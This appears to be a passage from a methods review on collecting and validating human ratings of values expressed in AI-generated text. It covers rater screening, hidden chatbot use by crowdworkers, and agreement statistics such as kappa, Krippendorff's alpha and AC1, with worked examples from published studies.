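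**Training and a qualification task** come next. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2023) describes an unusually thorough version for Mechanical Turk workers who would rate summaries. Workers read definitions of six qualities, with good and bad examples of each, then had to explain the instructions in their own words. They answered yes or no on each quality for three summaries, and the researchers compared these answers with their own. The last summary came with an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers.

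Of 200 workers, 62 failed the attention check. Only 26 passed it and made few enough mistakes to continue. They could then take an endurance task, which involved rating 40 summaries over about an hour, and 12 finished it. Those 12 were 6% of the original group, and finding them cost $42.80 each.

The screening greatly improved agreement. In a later task, eight of the 12 screened workers reached an alpha of 0.53, while 276 workers who had passed only the platform filters reached 0.08. It is much less clear that the screened workers were right. On a sample of 50 questions, their scores had a correlation of 0.03 with experts' scores. The sample was too small for a precise estimate (the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65), but Zhang and colleagues concede that their procedure doesn't guarantee correct answers.

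A gating question is one that a worker must get right to continue. *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) gave applicants three clear statements with five questions each, and admitted only those who got all 15 right. In a study of values, a good gating question would be whether the reply recommending the cybersecurity start-up that may fold within a year expresses security. A rater who says it does hasn't understood the definition.

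Researchers should screen raters using only clear cases. Suppose they also used the reply about keeping up the family feast for Grandmother's sake, and accepted only "tradition" as the correct answer. They would exclude anyone who chose "conformity", which is also a sensible reading. The remaining raters would agree with the researchers and with each other partly because the researchers had removed those who didn't. Even after screening, agreement can stay low, as it did among the 1,079 raters whom Epstein and colleagues trained and screened.

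Evidence from detecting AI text suggests that training with feedback helps little. Dugan and colleagues showed players the right answer after every round, and over ten rounds the players improved little or not at all. Clark and colleagues tried three training methods, and Synced (2021) reports that none significantly improved people's ability to spot machine text, while agreement stayed low. Training may work better for judging values, since a definition is easier to teach than how to recognize machine prose. Skipping training is still risky. *The Next Chapter* (2023) admitted only workers who passed a reading test, gave them two worked examples and no further training, and found large disagreements about the quality of stories. It suggests hiring professional authors or English teachers instead.

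**Attention checks** can continue during the main task. In the RoFT pilot, 10% of the passages contained an instruction to answer "human-written" at every step, and about 25% of the workers failed to follow it. Removing those workers cut the number of annotations by 43%, from 3,244 to 1,848. The loss was greater than 25% presumably because some of them had contributed far more annotations than most.

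The removal barely changed agreement, with 18.3% of pairs of annotations picking the same sentence before it and 18.6% after. In Zhang and colleagues' qualification task, by contrast, leaving out those who failed the check raised average alpha from 0.25 to 0.41. The difficulty of the players' task may explain the difference. Attention checks remove people who aren't reading, but even attentive players found the exact sentence only 16% of the time.

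Researchers can also check how long raters take. Mechanical Turk's clock overstates this time because it keeps running on tasks that a worker has accepted but not started. One worker in Karpinska and colleagues' study averaged six minutes per story by that clock, but the median time between the worker's submissions was 13 seconds, about a quarter of what the fastest teacher needed. When the researchers removed everyone with a median under 40 seconds, they lost 42% of their ratings on average, and up to 72% in one experiment.

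One way to keep workers from rushing is to make them wait. *Style Over Substance* blocked answers for the first 20 seconds. It also capped each worker at 20 ratings, so that a few fast workers couldn't supply most of the data. But workers can wait out a delay without reading. Filtering by time afterwards also has limits. Zhang and colleagues kept only those unscreened workers who had taken long enough to read the material and had finished at least three tasks. This left 25 of the 276, and agreement barely changed.

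**Pay** varies widely. Zhang and colleagues list an hourly wage of $2 for their qualification task and $7.50 for the endurance task. Fabbri and colleagues aimed for $12, *In Search of the Long-Tail* aimed for $15, and Russell and colleagues paid about $15 to $30. The studies differ in too many other ways to show whether higher pay improves ratings. But a flat fee per item rewards speed, and Dugan and colleagues note that their workers earned the same whether or not their answers were correct.

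Instead of removing weak raters, researchers can give them less weight. Snow and colleagues already had expert labels for their items. They used most of these labels to estimate how often each worker was right, and tested the weighted votes on the rest. In the simple version of their method, a worker who is right with probability a gets a vote with weight

log(a / (1 − a)).

A worker who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. With natural logarithms, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20. The 90% worker can outvote five of the 60% workers, whose weights add to 2.03. A fuller version of the method also tracks which way each worker tends to err. It raised accuracy by about four percentage points on one task and three on another.

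Without expert labels, software can estimate each worker's competence from how workers' answers agree. Zhang and colleagues tried this on their 276 unscreened workers. With the strictest setting, alpha rose to 0.75, but only 7.6% of the workers remained, and they had covered only 18 of the 30 tasks. Some of that rise is automatic, because selecting workers who agree with each other raises the measured agreement.

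Screening is mainly useful for removing raters who don't read the text. Readers of a study also need to know how its raters were screened, but many papers leave this out. Karpinska and colleagues reviewed 45 papers that relied on Mechanical Turk workers. Of these, 32 omitted worker qualifications and 35 omitted pay.

### Raters who use AI to answer

A rater who passes all these checks may still be getting the answers from a chatbot. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (*Communications of the ACM*) reports two experiments from 2023 on how common this was. In the first, 161 workers on Prolific summarized scientific abstracts. About a third were estimated to have used a language model, based on a classifier trained on older human summaries and on AI ones. The workers' copying and pasting supported the estimate, as the classifier flagged 55% of the summaries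 from workers who had pasted text and 9% of the rest.

The second experiment tested ways to prevent AI use among 720 workers. The researchers asked some workers directly not to use AI, asked others indirectly by telling them to do their best to summarize "in your own words", and made no request of the rest. For some workers, they also showed the abstract as an image or disabled copy and paste. Estimated AI use was 27.6% with no measures and 15.9% with a direct request and an image. The indirect request had no clear effect.

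Only 11 of the 31 workers who showed strong signs of AI use admitted it when asked afterwards, so asking missed most of the cases. The direct request also had a drawback, since workers who received it kept fewer of the abstract's key terms in their summaries. The image trick is now less effective because ChatGPT gained the ability to read images while the researchers were still writing the article.

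Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI use in their data. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years of experience, which suggests that some of the less experienced researchers had missed it. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

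The 44 researchers' main warning signs were an AI-like writing style and suspiciously fast answers. More than half excluded the affected answers, but 14% kept them in the data without special treatment. Nearly all had expected the problem. Of the ten who expected it but took no precautions, half hadn't known what to do.

Newer evidence is more worrying. According to Velutharambath and colleagues, a 2025 study by Westwood found that AI-written answers can pass standard quality checks. It also found that AI agents can complete whole surveys with no person involved, and that these agents are much harder to detect than people who use AI for help. Attention checks and qualification quizzes test whether respondents follow written instructions, which current models do easily.

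Most of this research concerns written answers, and ratings may be different. Clicking a number is less work than summarizing an abstract, so raters have less reason to use a chatbot for it. The CACM article nevertheless expected the habit to spread to multiple-choice questions. If it does, it will be harder to detect, because a number has no writing style to check. Researchers can ask for a written explanation with each rating, as Russell and colleagues did, partly to make sure that their raters had read the texts. But tired workers would be most tempted to use a chatbot for that explanation.

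### What this does to a human check on an AI judge

Researchers validate an automatic judge by checking whether it agrees with people. If some of the ratings they collect come from language models, they are partly comparing one model with another. Models that share training data or tendencies may also make the same mistakes, which would make the judge look better than it is.

Suppose a judge agrees with human readers 70% of the time and with a popular chatbot 95% of the time. If a third of the supposedly human ratings come from the chatbot, researchers would report about 78% agreement, eight points higher than the judge's actual agreement with human readers.

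A majority vote offers limited protection against raters who use chatbots. If each of three raters has a one-in-three chance of using one, independently of the others, then at least two of them will use one on 7 of every 27 items, or 26%. On those items, chatbot answers would usually determine the majority label. Chatbot use would probably also raise agreement among raters, which is usually taken as a sign of good data but would here be a sign of contamination. In the CACM experiments, the summaries that the classifier flagged as AI-written were more alike than the human ones, and ratings from the same chatbot are likely to be more alike too. However, the one-in-three figure comes from a writing task in 2023, and the rate for ratings could be much lower or higher.

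AI help doesn't necessarily make a rating less accurate. On the 50 questions where Zhang and colleagues' screened workers had a correlation of 0.03 with experts, GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.83, so a worker who secretly asked GPT-4 might well have given better answers. That would be fine if the aim were only to label summaries correctly, but not if it were to check a model such as GPT-4, because the ratings would then have to come from a source other than that model.

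Crowdworkers' main advantages were their low price and their independence from the researchers, but hidden AI use undermines that independence. One researcher in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey prefers to work with a small in-house group and review its answers regularly. Anand and colleagues told their evaluator not to use an AI assistant, a search engine or even a grammar checker. Such a rule is hard to enforce with strangers online, though it is easy to trust when the evaluator is an author. Students who rate in a supervised room fall somewhere between crowdworkers and in-house raters. There are few of them, and they may share the researchers' reading of the definitions, but a supervisor can see that they are doing the rating themselves.

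## Measuring agreement, with a worked example

The user study by Jin and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand. They took 100 prompts, ten for each Schwartz value, and collected one output per prompt from each of three steering methods: a plain prompt, an older activation method, and ConVA. Their three raters, who had a high-school level of English, answered the yes-or-no questions about control success and fluency for each of the 300 outputs.

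| Votes on an output | Control success | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Three yes | 162 | 283 |
| Two yes, one no | 10 | 3 |
| One yes, two no | 13 | 0 |
| Three no | 115 | 14 |

These counts are a reconstruction, because Jin and colleagues didn't publish the votes. They published each rater's yes rate for each method, a kappa for each question, and a comparison with GPT-4o as an automatic judge. Only one set of counts fits all these figures, if one doubtful digit (discussed below) is a 9.

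### Percent agreement

Percent agreement is the share of cases in which raters gave the same answer. It can be computed in two ways when there are three raters, but only one when there are two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts the items on which all annotators agree. By this method, Jin and colleagues' raters all agreed on 277 of 300 outputs for control success (92.3%) and 297 of 300 for fluency (99.0%).

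The other way is to count pairs of raters. Three raters make three pairs, and when the vote splits, only the two raters in the majority agree with each other. A split vote therefore counts as one third instead of zero, which raises the figures to 94.9% and 99.3%.

Labelers can each accept nearly every item and still disagree about which ones to reject. Jin and colleagues also had three labelers check 200 of the sentences they used to find value directions inside the model. The labelers accepted 98%, 99% and 95% of the sentences, which the paper calls a "high agreement rate", but each figure describes one labeler alone. They rejected 4, 2 and 10 sentences, and the paper doesn't report whether any of these were the same. The chance-corrected agreement (explained next) would be 0.49 if the rejections overlapped as much as possible and −0.03 if no two labelers rejected the same sentence. Still,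 the labelers agreed that nearly all the sentences were good, which was the main thing Jin and colleagues needed to know.

### Correcting for chance

Two people who answer "fluent" 95% of the time will usually agree, even if neither of them reads the texts. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The top of the fraction is how much the raters' agreement exceeded chance, and the bottom is the most it could have exceeded chance.

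Fleiss' kappa is the version for three or more raters who sort items into categories with no order. Every item needs the same number of ratings. If n raters judge each item, and n_ij of them put item i in category j, then the share of agreeing pairs on that item is

P_i = Σ n_ij(n_ij − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where the sum runs over the categories. Pₒ is the average of P_i over all items. Pₑ is the sum of the squared shares of each category among all the ratings.

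For fluency, 297 outputs have a P_i of 1 and the three split votes have a P_i of 1/3, so Pₒ is 298/300, or 0.9933. The raters answered "fluent" 855 times out of 900, which is 95%. Two answers drawn at random from that pile would match with probability

Pₑ = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905.

Kappa is then (0.9933 − 0.905) / 0.095 = 0.930, and Jin and colleagues report 0.9298.

Control success had 23 split votes, so Pₒ is 0.9489. The raters answered yes 519 times out of 900 (57.7%), which makes Pₑ 0.5118. Kappa is 0.8953, again as reported.

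The two kappas are close, even though the raters split almost eight times as often on control success, because chance alone would have produced a lot of disagreement about control success and very little about fluency. If the raters had also split on 23 outputs for fluency, with the same 95% yes rate, the fluency kappa would have been 0.46. Each extra split vote lowers the fluency kappa by about 0.023 and the control success kappa by less than 0.005.

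The doubtful digit is in the first rater's yes rate for the plain prompt. At least one digital copy of the paper gives it as 0.30, but this doesn't fit the reported kappa. The other two raters answered yes to 40 and 43 of the same 100 outputs. If the first rater had answered yes to only 30, at least 13 outputs would have split votes, and the rates for the other two methods require at least 5 and 8 more. With 26 split votes, kappa could be no higher than 0.88. Only a rate of 0.39 gives the reported 0.8953 exactly, so the 0.30 is probably a misread 0.39.

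### Comparing two raters, one of them a machine

Cohen's kappa is for exactly two raters. The formula is the same, except that Pₑ uses each rater's own yes rate instead of pooling everyone's answers:

Pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

This matters when one rater answers yes more often than the other. Jin and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to compare GPT-4o with the majority vote of their three raters. The agreement, precision and recall they report are enough to rebuild the counts.

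| | Control success | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 166 | 282 |
| Only GPT-4o yes | 12 | 1 |
| Only the raters' majority yes | 6 | 4 |
| Both no | 116 | 13 |
| Percent agreement | 94.0% | 98.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.877 | 0.830 |

(The same counts make it possible to correct GPT-4o's scores on outputs that no person rated, which a later section works through.)

For control success, GPT-4o answered yes to 178 outputs (59.3%) and the majority answered yes to 172 (57.3%). Chance agreement is therefore 0.593 × 0.573 + 0.407 × 0.427 = 0.514, and kappa is (0.940 − 0.514) / 0.486 = 0.877.

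For fluency, percent agreement is higher but kappa is lower. Nearly every output was fluent, so a program that labeled all 300 outputs "fluent" would match the raters on 286 of them, or 95.3%, but have a kappa of 0.

The fluency kappa therefore depends heavily on the 14 outputs that the raters found disfluent. GPT-4o caught 13 of them, but with so few cases, the 95% interval for its true catch rate runs from about 69% to 99%. If it had missed one more, kappa would have fallen from 0.83 to 0.79. If it had caught only 10, near the bottom of that interval, kappa would have been 0.70, while percent agreement would still have been above 97%.

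All 14 disfluent outputs came from the older activation method. Even a perfect score would mostly have shown that GPT-4o can spot the kind of damage this method causes, such as "holays" for "holidays". It would be weaker evidence that GPT-4o can spot repetitive or incoherent text from another steering method.

A kappa should also have an interval. The usual large-sample formula gives about 0.68 to 0.98 for fluency and 0.82 to 0.93 for control success. *AVCORP* (2026), a study of deception in a hidden-role game, instead used the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws items at random from the sample, with replacement, and recomputes kappa each time. The middle 95% of the 2,000 results formed the interval, which was 0.89 to 1.00 for a kappa of 0.96 based on 97 items.

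### When nearly every answer is the same

Suppose Jin and colleagues had asked about fluency only for the 100 ConVA outputs. All the raters agreed on 99 of them, and one rater answered no on the other. Fleiss' kappa for this subset is −0.003, slightly below the level expected by chance, even though the same raters reached 0.93 on the full set.

Statisticians call this the prevalence problem, or the kappa paradox, and it also lowered the kappa in *Value Kaleidoscope*. Chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements bring observed agreement down close to it.

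*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger example. A language model labeled each step in the work of AI research agents, for instance as a hypothesis or a test, and how the steps were connected. Three domain experts then reviewed a sample of the labels. On average, two experts agreed on 92.6% of them, but the average kappa was only 0.067 because the experts judged nearly all the labels correct, which made high agreement likely by chance.

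Ríos-García and colleagues therefore also report PABAK, a prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, which was 0.853. For two categories, PABAK is 2Pₒ − 1. This is percent agreement on a different scale, so it adds no information to the 92.6%.

Gwet's AC1 is another common alternative. It keeps the kappa formula but changes the chance term, which for yes/no answers becomes 2p(1 − p), where p is the average yes rate. At a yes rate of 95%, chance agreement is 9.5% under AC1 and 90.5% under kappa. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) argues that kappa isn't meaningful when ratings are this unbalanced and should always be reported with percent agreement and a measure such as AC1.

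Reporting all three is good advice, but the formula only partly explains a low kappa in these cases. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions and answers in Bangla, two raters each approved 95.0% of the pairs they checked. The yes rate for fluency in Jin and colleagues' study was the same, so Pₑ is again 0.905. But the raters in *BanTMedQA* agreed on 90.4% of pairs, which gives a kappa of −0.011. Jin and colleagues' raters reached a kappa of 0.93 with the same yes rate, so a very high yes rate doesn't force kappa down to zero.

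The difference lies in the rare answers. Each rater in *BanTMedQA* rejected about 5% of the pairs, and they disagreed on 9.6%, so both can have rejected only about 0.2%, or roughly one in fifty of the pairs that either rejected. By contrast, Jin and colleagues' raters were unanimous on 14 of the 17 outputs that any of them found disfluent. AC1 for *BanTMedQA* is 0.894, which sounds excellent but doesn't show how rarely the raters agreed on a rejection. *BanTMedQA* doesn't claim high chance-corrected agreement.

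The experts in Ríos-García and colleagues' study had the same difficulty. One pair agreed on 98.8% of 415 labels, but their kappa was −0.006. They disagreed on five labels, and the negative kappa means that they never both rejected the same label. Their ratings are good evidence that most of the labels were right, but almost no evidence that the experts would agree on which ones were wrong.

Kappa can therefore show differences that the alternatives do not. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether individual points in reviews of research papers were correct.

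| Who wrote the review | Points judged twice | Percent agreement | AC1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 568 | 84.7% | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| AI | 340 | 87.6% | 0.84 | 0.47 |

The two sets look almost alike by percent agreement and AC1, but the large gap in kappa suggests that the scientists agreed much more often about which of the AI's points were wrong.

Kappa is uninformative when one rater gives every item the same answer. Pₒ and Pₑ are then equal, so kappa is 0 no matter how the other rater's answers vary. This happened in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026). If both raters give every item the same answer, as they did for one set of 200 items in *AVCORP*, kappa is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

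When answers are spread more evenly, the choice of statistic hardly matters. Two experts in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.52 and an AC1 of 0.55 on one question, and 0.66 and 0.67 on another.

The best remedy is to print the full table of counts, since readers can compute any statistic from it. Including more of the rare cases in the sample also helps. Testing a fluency judge, for example, requires many disfluent outputs, preferably from several steering methods.

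### Scores, gaps and missing ratings

Fleiss' and Cohen's kappa treat every disagreement alike. That is fine for yes/no answers but too strict for a scale, where a 4 against a 5 is a much smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 6. Weighted kappa, for two raters and an ordered scale, takes the distance into account:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij o_ij) / (Σ w_ij e_ij)

Here o_ij is the share of items that the first rater scored i and the second scored j, and e_ij is the share expected by chance. The weight w_ij is the distance |i − j| with linear weights and the square of that distance with quadratic weights, so it is zero when the scores match. On a scale from 1 to 6, a gap of one point has a weight of 1 under both schemes, but a gap of five points has a weight of 5 with linear weights and 25 with quadratic weights. *COGTRL* (2026) uses quadratic weights because they count large gaps more heavily, and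 reports a weighted kappa of 0.67 among unpaid volunteers.

Weighting doesn't change kappa when there are only two categories, because every disagreement is the same size. GPT-4o's kappa on control success would stay at 0.877.

Weighting doesn't solve the prevalence problem either. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators scored summaries of legal reasoning. For form, they gave almost every summary a 4 or a 5. Their scores were identical 78.6% of the time and never more than one point apart, but weighted kappa was −0.11. On another measure in the same study, where the numbers were well spread out, weighted kappa was 0.91 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic weights.

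Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these measures. It works with any number of raters and several kinds of scale, and it allows for missing ratings. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item. Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two ratings drawn from the whole dataset. For unordered categories (nominal alpha), two ratings have a disagreement of 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For numerical ratings (interval alpha), the disagreement is the squared difference between the two ratings.

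On Jin and colleagues' data, alpha is 0.8954 for control success and 0.9299 for fluency, both within 0.0001 of Fleiss' kappa. The two measures are nearly the same when the dataset is large and complete, so alpha adds nothing in a study like this one.

Alpha is more useful when raters see different items. In *Semi-Automated & Collaborative Online Training Module For Improving Communication Skills* (2017), people rated videos of one another speaking. One group had 26 raters and 143 videos, but each video got only about six ratings, so more than three quarters of the possible ratings were missing. Crowdsourced data often has similar gaps because each worker rates only a few items.

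Researchers with numerical scores often report an intraclass correlation instead. This is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the texts, rather than from differences between raters or random error. There are several versions, so researchers have to name the one they used. *From Judgments to Issues* uses one that counts a consistently harsher rater as a source of disagreement. An ordinary correlation ignores harshness, so two raters have a perfect correlation of 1 even if one always scores exactly one point below the other.

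Some agreement measures can be high even when raters can't tell texts apart. In *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had pairs of annotators score 8,617 texts from 1 to 5 on four qualities. They report an agreement of 0.84 on r_wg, an index that compares the variance of the ratings with the largest variance possible. The average score was about 4.3. If two people each tossed a coin to choose between 4 and 5 for every text, their scores would differ by at most one point, so their r_wg would be above 0.9, but their kappa would be about 0. An r_wg of 0.84 therefore isn't good evidence that the annotators were reliable, though they may well have been.

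### Agreement about texts and agreement about systems

Raters can disagree about many individual texts and still agree about which system is better. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) studied models that turn data such as weather readings and hockey results into text. Three researchers involved in the work marked and categorized every error they found in 240 outputs from four systems. The study reports alpha for three units.

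| What the raters had to agree on | Alpha |
|---|---|
| The type of error, if any, at each token (a word or part of a word) | 0.37 |
| The number of errors in each output | 0.58 |
| The average number of errors for each system | 0.90 |

All three figures come from the same marks by the same people. Part of the rise in agreement comes from dropping detail. If one rater marks "5000 mAh" as an error and another marks "Li-Ion 5000 mAh", they disagree about some tokens but each count one error. They would also each count one error if they had marked different mistakes. The rest of the rise comes from averaging, since a rater who is too strict on one output and too lenient on the next ends up with about the right total for the system.

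Averaging doesn't help when raters disagree about what they are looking for. For "misleading" errors, alpha was 0.02 for tokens, 0.03 for outputs and −0.07 for systems. Song and colleagues conclude from the overall figure of 0.90 that their ranking of the systems is sound, which seems fair. But that figure wouldn't justify using one rater's marks to decide whether a particular weather report is accurate.

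The same comparison works for control success in Jin and colleagues' study, where the systems are the three steering methods.

| Yes rate | Plain prompt | Older activation method | ConVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 39% (corrected) | 49% | 79% |
| Rater 2 | 40% | 52% | 87% |
| Rater 3 | 43% | 47% | 83% |

All three raters ranked the methods in the same order. Interval alpha on these nine rates is 0.98, compared with 0.90 for individual outputs. The 0.98 is high, but it comes from only three methods, one of which was far ahead of the others.

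Raters can also agree about a system without agreeing about its individual outputs. Three raters could each answer yes to 83 ConVA outputs, but each choose a different set of 83. Their yes rates would match exactly, while their agreement on individual outputs might be no better than chance. Jin and colleagues' raters agreed much more than chance would predict, but only the kappa on individual outputs shows this. Researchers who want to train or check an automatic judge on single replies should report how well raters agree on single replies.

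### Where 0.6 and 0.8 come from

Jin and colleagues describe a kappa above 0.6 as substantial agreement. The label goes back to a 1977 paper by the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* lists their bands:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | No agreement |
| 0.01–0.20 | None to slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
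| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch called the divisions arbitrary and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which neurologists had diagnosed patients with multiple sclerosis. Klaus Krippendorff later proposed stricter limits for alpha of at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and at least 0.667 for tentative ones.

Later papers repeat these numbers loosely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls values above 0.6 "generally considered acceptable" and values above 0.8 strong, without giving a reason for either. *Citation Recommendation based on Argumentative Zoning of User Queries* (2025) labels anything over 0.6 "almost perfect", then describes its own kappa of 0.68 as substantial. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), which used two language models as raters, sets a target of 0.67 for alpha but adds verbal labels like those for kappa. It calls 0.63 "moderate", though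 0.63 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale.

A bigger weakness is that researchers can move a result into a different band by changing the statistic. The scientists who judged the human-written reviews had a kappa of 0.12 and an AC1 of 0.81 on the same 568 points, which the paper labels "slight" and "almost perfect". The band also depends on the sample. Jin and colleagues' fluency raters show "almost perfect" agreement on all 300 outputs but "no agreement" on the ConVA outputs alone. GPT-4o's fluency kappa would drop a band if GPT-4o had missed one more output. A fixed cut-off would also rule out most other studies of values, whose texts are often harder to label than replies steered toward a single value.

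The level of agreement needed depends on what the ratings are for. Suppose a rater gives the wrong answer at random on one output in ten. Two such raters would agree 82% of the time, and if about half the right answers were yes, their kappa would be 0.64. In Jin and colleagues' study, the average yes rate was 83% for ConVA and 41% for the plain prompt, a gap of 42 points. Random errors at that rate would shrink the gap to about 34 points, which would still clearly show which method conveyed the values better. But if the two methods were only four points apart, the gap would shrink to about three, which is hard to detect with 100 outputs per method. A single rater judging whether one particular reply expressed security would still be wrong one time in ten.

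## How far people agree on the values a text expresses

The kappa of 0.90 that Jin and colleagues' raters reached on control success is near the top of the published range. Agreement was close to the bottom of that range in a far larger study by Epstein and colleagues, who asked 1,079 Americans to judge which of the 19 Schwartz values appeared in ordinary posts from X (formerly Twitter). Two people who read the same post usually listed quite different values.

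### The X study

The posts came from the feeds of 281 X users, who installed a browser extension that collected the posts they were shown. Epstein and colleagues used GPT-4o to remove posts that readers couldn't follow or that weren't safe for work. Because some values are rare, they also used it to find posts likely to express each value. The 5,211 posts that people rated therefore probably expressed more values than posts in an ordinary feed do.

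Each rater first trained on four invented posts that clearly expressed particular values, and couldn't continue without choosing the right answer. Raters then took a gating test of four more clear cases and needed at least two right to pass. The test was easy to pass, since someone with a 50% chance of guessing each answer would pass 69% of the time.

Those who passed rated 30 posts each, which took about an hour, and the median post had six raters. For each post, raters first marked the broad groups of values they saw, then opened only those groups and scored the values inside from 0 to 6. This saves time, but two raters who disagree about whether a broad group is present will differ on every value that one of them then finds in it.

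Epstein and colleagues ranked the 19 values in each post by each rater's scores and compared the rankings. The average correlation was 0.201 between two raters and 0.260 between one rater and the rounded average of everyone else who rated the post.

### What a correlation of 0.20 means

Epstein and colleagues warn that rank correlation understates agreement when most scores are zero, as they were here. Suppose one rater gives a post 1 for caring, another gives it 1 for tolerance, and each gives 0 to every other value. They agree on 17 of the 19 values, but the correlation between their rankings is −1/18. If both raters give every value a 0, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the post drops out of the average.

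A small addition by one rater can also lower the correlation. If both raters give caring a 5 and every other value a 0, the correlation is 1, but it falls to 0.73 if one of them also gives tolerance a 1.

Epstein and colleagues also report how far a typical rater's score was from the average of the other raters' scores. Over all 19 values, the gap was 1.11 points on a scale from 0 to 6, which suggests much closer agreement than a correlation of 0.20. But unlike the correlation, which can understate agreement, this measure can overstate it, because raters who all give a rare value a 0 appear to agree about it.

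The table shows the three most disputed values and the four least disputed. The last two columns give the average human score on posts that GPT-4o had flagged for the value in advance, and on all other posts.

| Value | Average gap between a rater and the others | Average score, flagged posts | Average score, other posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1.62 | 2.55 | 1.24 |
| Humility | 1.62 | 1.43 | 1.35 |
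| Dependability | 1.51 | 1.87 | 1.24 |
| Preservation of nature | 0.74 | 3.08 | 0.47 |
| Resources | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Dominance | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Personal security | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.21 |

Raters hardly ever saw personal security in the posts, which may be why they appear to agree on it most. Dominance is an even clearer case. Raters' scores for it differed by 0.65 points on average, but a rater who gave every post a 0 without reading any of them would have differed from the others by less than half a point. The low average difference for dominance is therefore no evidence that people can agree on which posts express it.

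Raters gave preservation of nature high scores on posts that GPT-4o had flagged for it and low scores on other posts. Their scores were also fairly close to one another, so they probably recognize this value in the same posts. By contrast, they saw humility almost as strongly in posts that GPT-4o had not flagged for it as in posts that it had.

### What raters disagreed about

Some raters explained their answers, and their comments suggest that they weren't always judging the same thing. One post reported that a severe solar storm was about to reach Earth. One rater judged the act of posting, thought it was good of the author to warn people, and saw concern for others. Another judged the storm itself, thought about the northern lights, and saw humility and a love of nature.

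In another post, a newly drafted football player thanked a fourth-grade teacher. One rater saw caring and dependability in the thanks. Another wrote that the post was about the player's success, which falls under achievement. Both readings are reasonable. An instruction to judge only what the author recommends or praises might have led the raters to agree, but more training on the definitions probably would not have.

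The raters' own values also had a limited effect. For 8 values, people were more likely to see the value in a post if they held it themselves. These were dominance, resources, achievement, stimulation, self-direction in thought, self-direction in action, personal security and societal security. The three most disputed values, caring, humility and dependability, are not among them, so raters' own values don't seem to explain the disagreement over those three.

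Epstein and colleagues suggest that people may project their values onto posts. People who care about achievement might also be better at noticing it when it is there. Without correct labels for the posts, researchers can't tell this skill from the error of projection.

### Clearer texts, one choice

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* used texts chosen for clarity. One language model labeled 70,649 short Russian texts, and a second labeled 43,165 of those. The two models chose the same value for 14,516 texts. From these the researchers took 1,000, with 100 for each of the ten basic values, favoring those with the highest scores.

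The annotators received an introduction to Schwartz's theory and could consult a guide with definitions and examples as they worked. Two models had already agreed on every text, but the two people who labeled each one chose the same value only 62.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.58, well short of 0.90.

The paper also reports a higher figure, based on a lenient standard. For 95.0% of the texts, at least one of the two annotators chose the reference label, which is the value the models had agreed on. Individually, the annotators chose the reference label 78% of the time. At that rate, two annotators choosing independently would produce at least one match on 1 − 0.22² = 95% of texts, and two matches on 0.78² = 61%. The observed figure for two matches was 61.1%.

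This near-perfect fit means the disagreement was spread widely over the texts. If a few hundred hard texts had caused most of it, both annotators would have tended to miss the reference label on the same ones. More texts would then have had two matches, and fewer would have had at least one. Either annotators made occasional mistakes on all kinds of text, or most texts could be read in more than one way. The two annotators agreed on a value different from the models' for only 13 texts.

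Some second readings probably involved values next to each other on Schwartz's circle. When 20 language models labeled the same texts, 51% of their errors were confusions between such neighbors, compared with 24% expected by chance, and the annotators may have confused them too.

### Values in arguments

Researchers had run into this problem before they studied AI text. For *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022) collected 5,270 short arguments, such as a claim that austerity helps reduce a country's deficit. Three crowdworkers read each argument and answered yes or no to whether someone making it might justify it by appealing to each of 54 values, including being polite, having no debts and having a stable society.

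Agreement between workers in the study by Kiesel and colleagues averaged an alpha of 0.49. The researchers had already rejected work that ignored the instructions and picked 27 workers to do most of the job, so this is agreement among people who had passed a trial. They attributed most of the disagreement to the number of values, which workers sometimes mixed up. This is plausible, since workers spent 2 minutes and 40 seconds on each argument, or about three seconds per value. But the study didn't test a shorter list for comparison, so the explanation remains an informed guess.

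Agreement was far lower in a small study that used the same 54 values. In *Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025), five annotators labelled 50 comments by residents of a Dutch municipality on its energy policy. Fleiss' kappa was 0.01 after the researchers grouped the values into 20 categories. The same annotators reached 0.51 when labelling topics, so they must have been reading the comments. Part of the difference may come from Fleiss' kappa itself, which assumes that each rater gives one label per text, while a comment can express several values.

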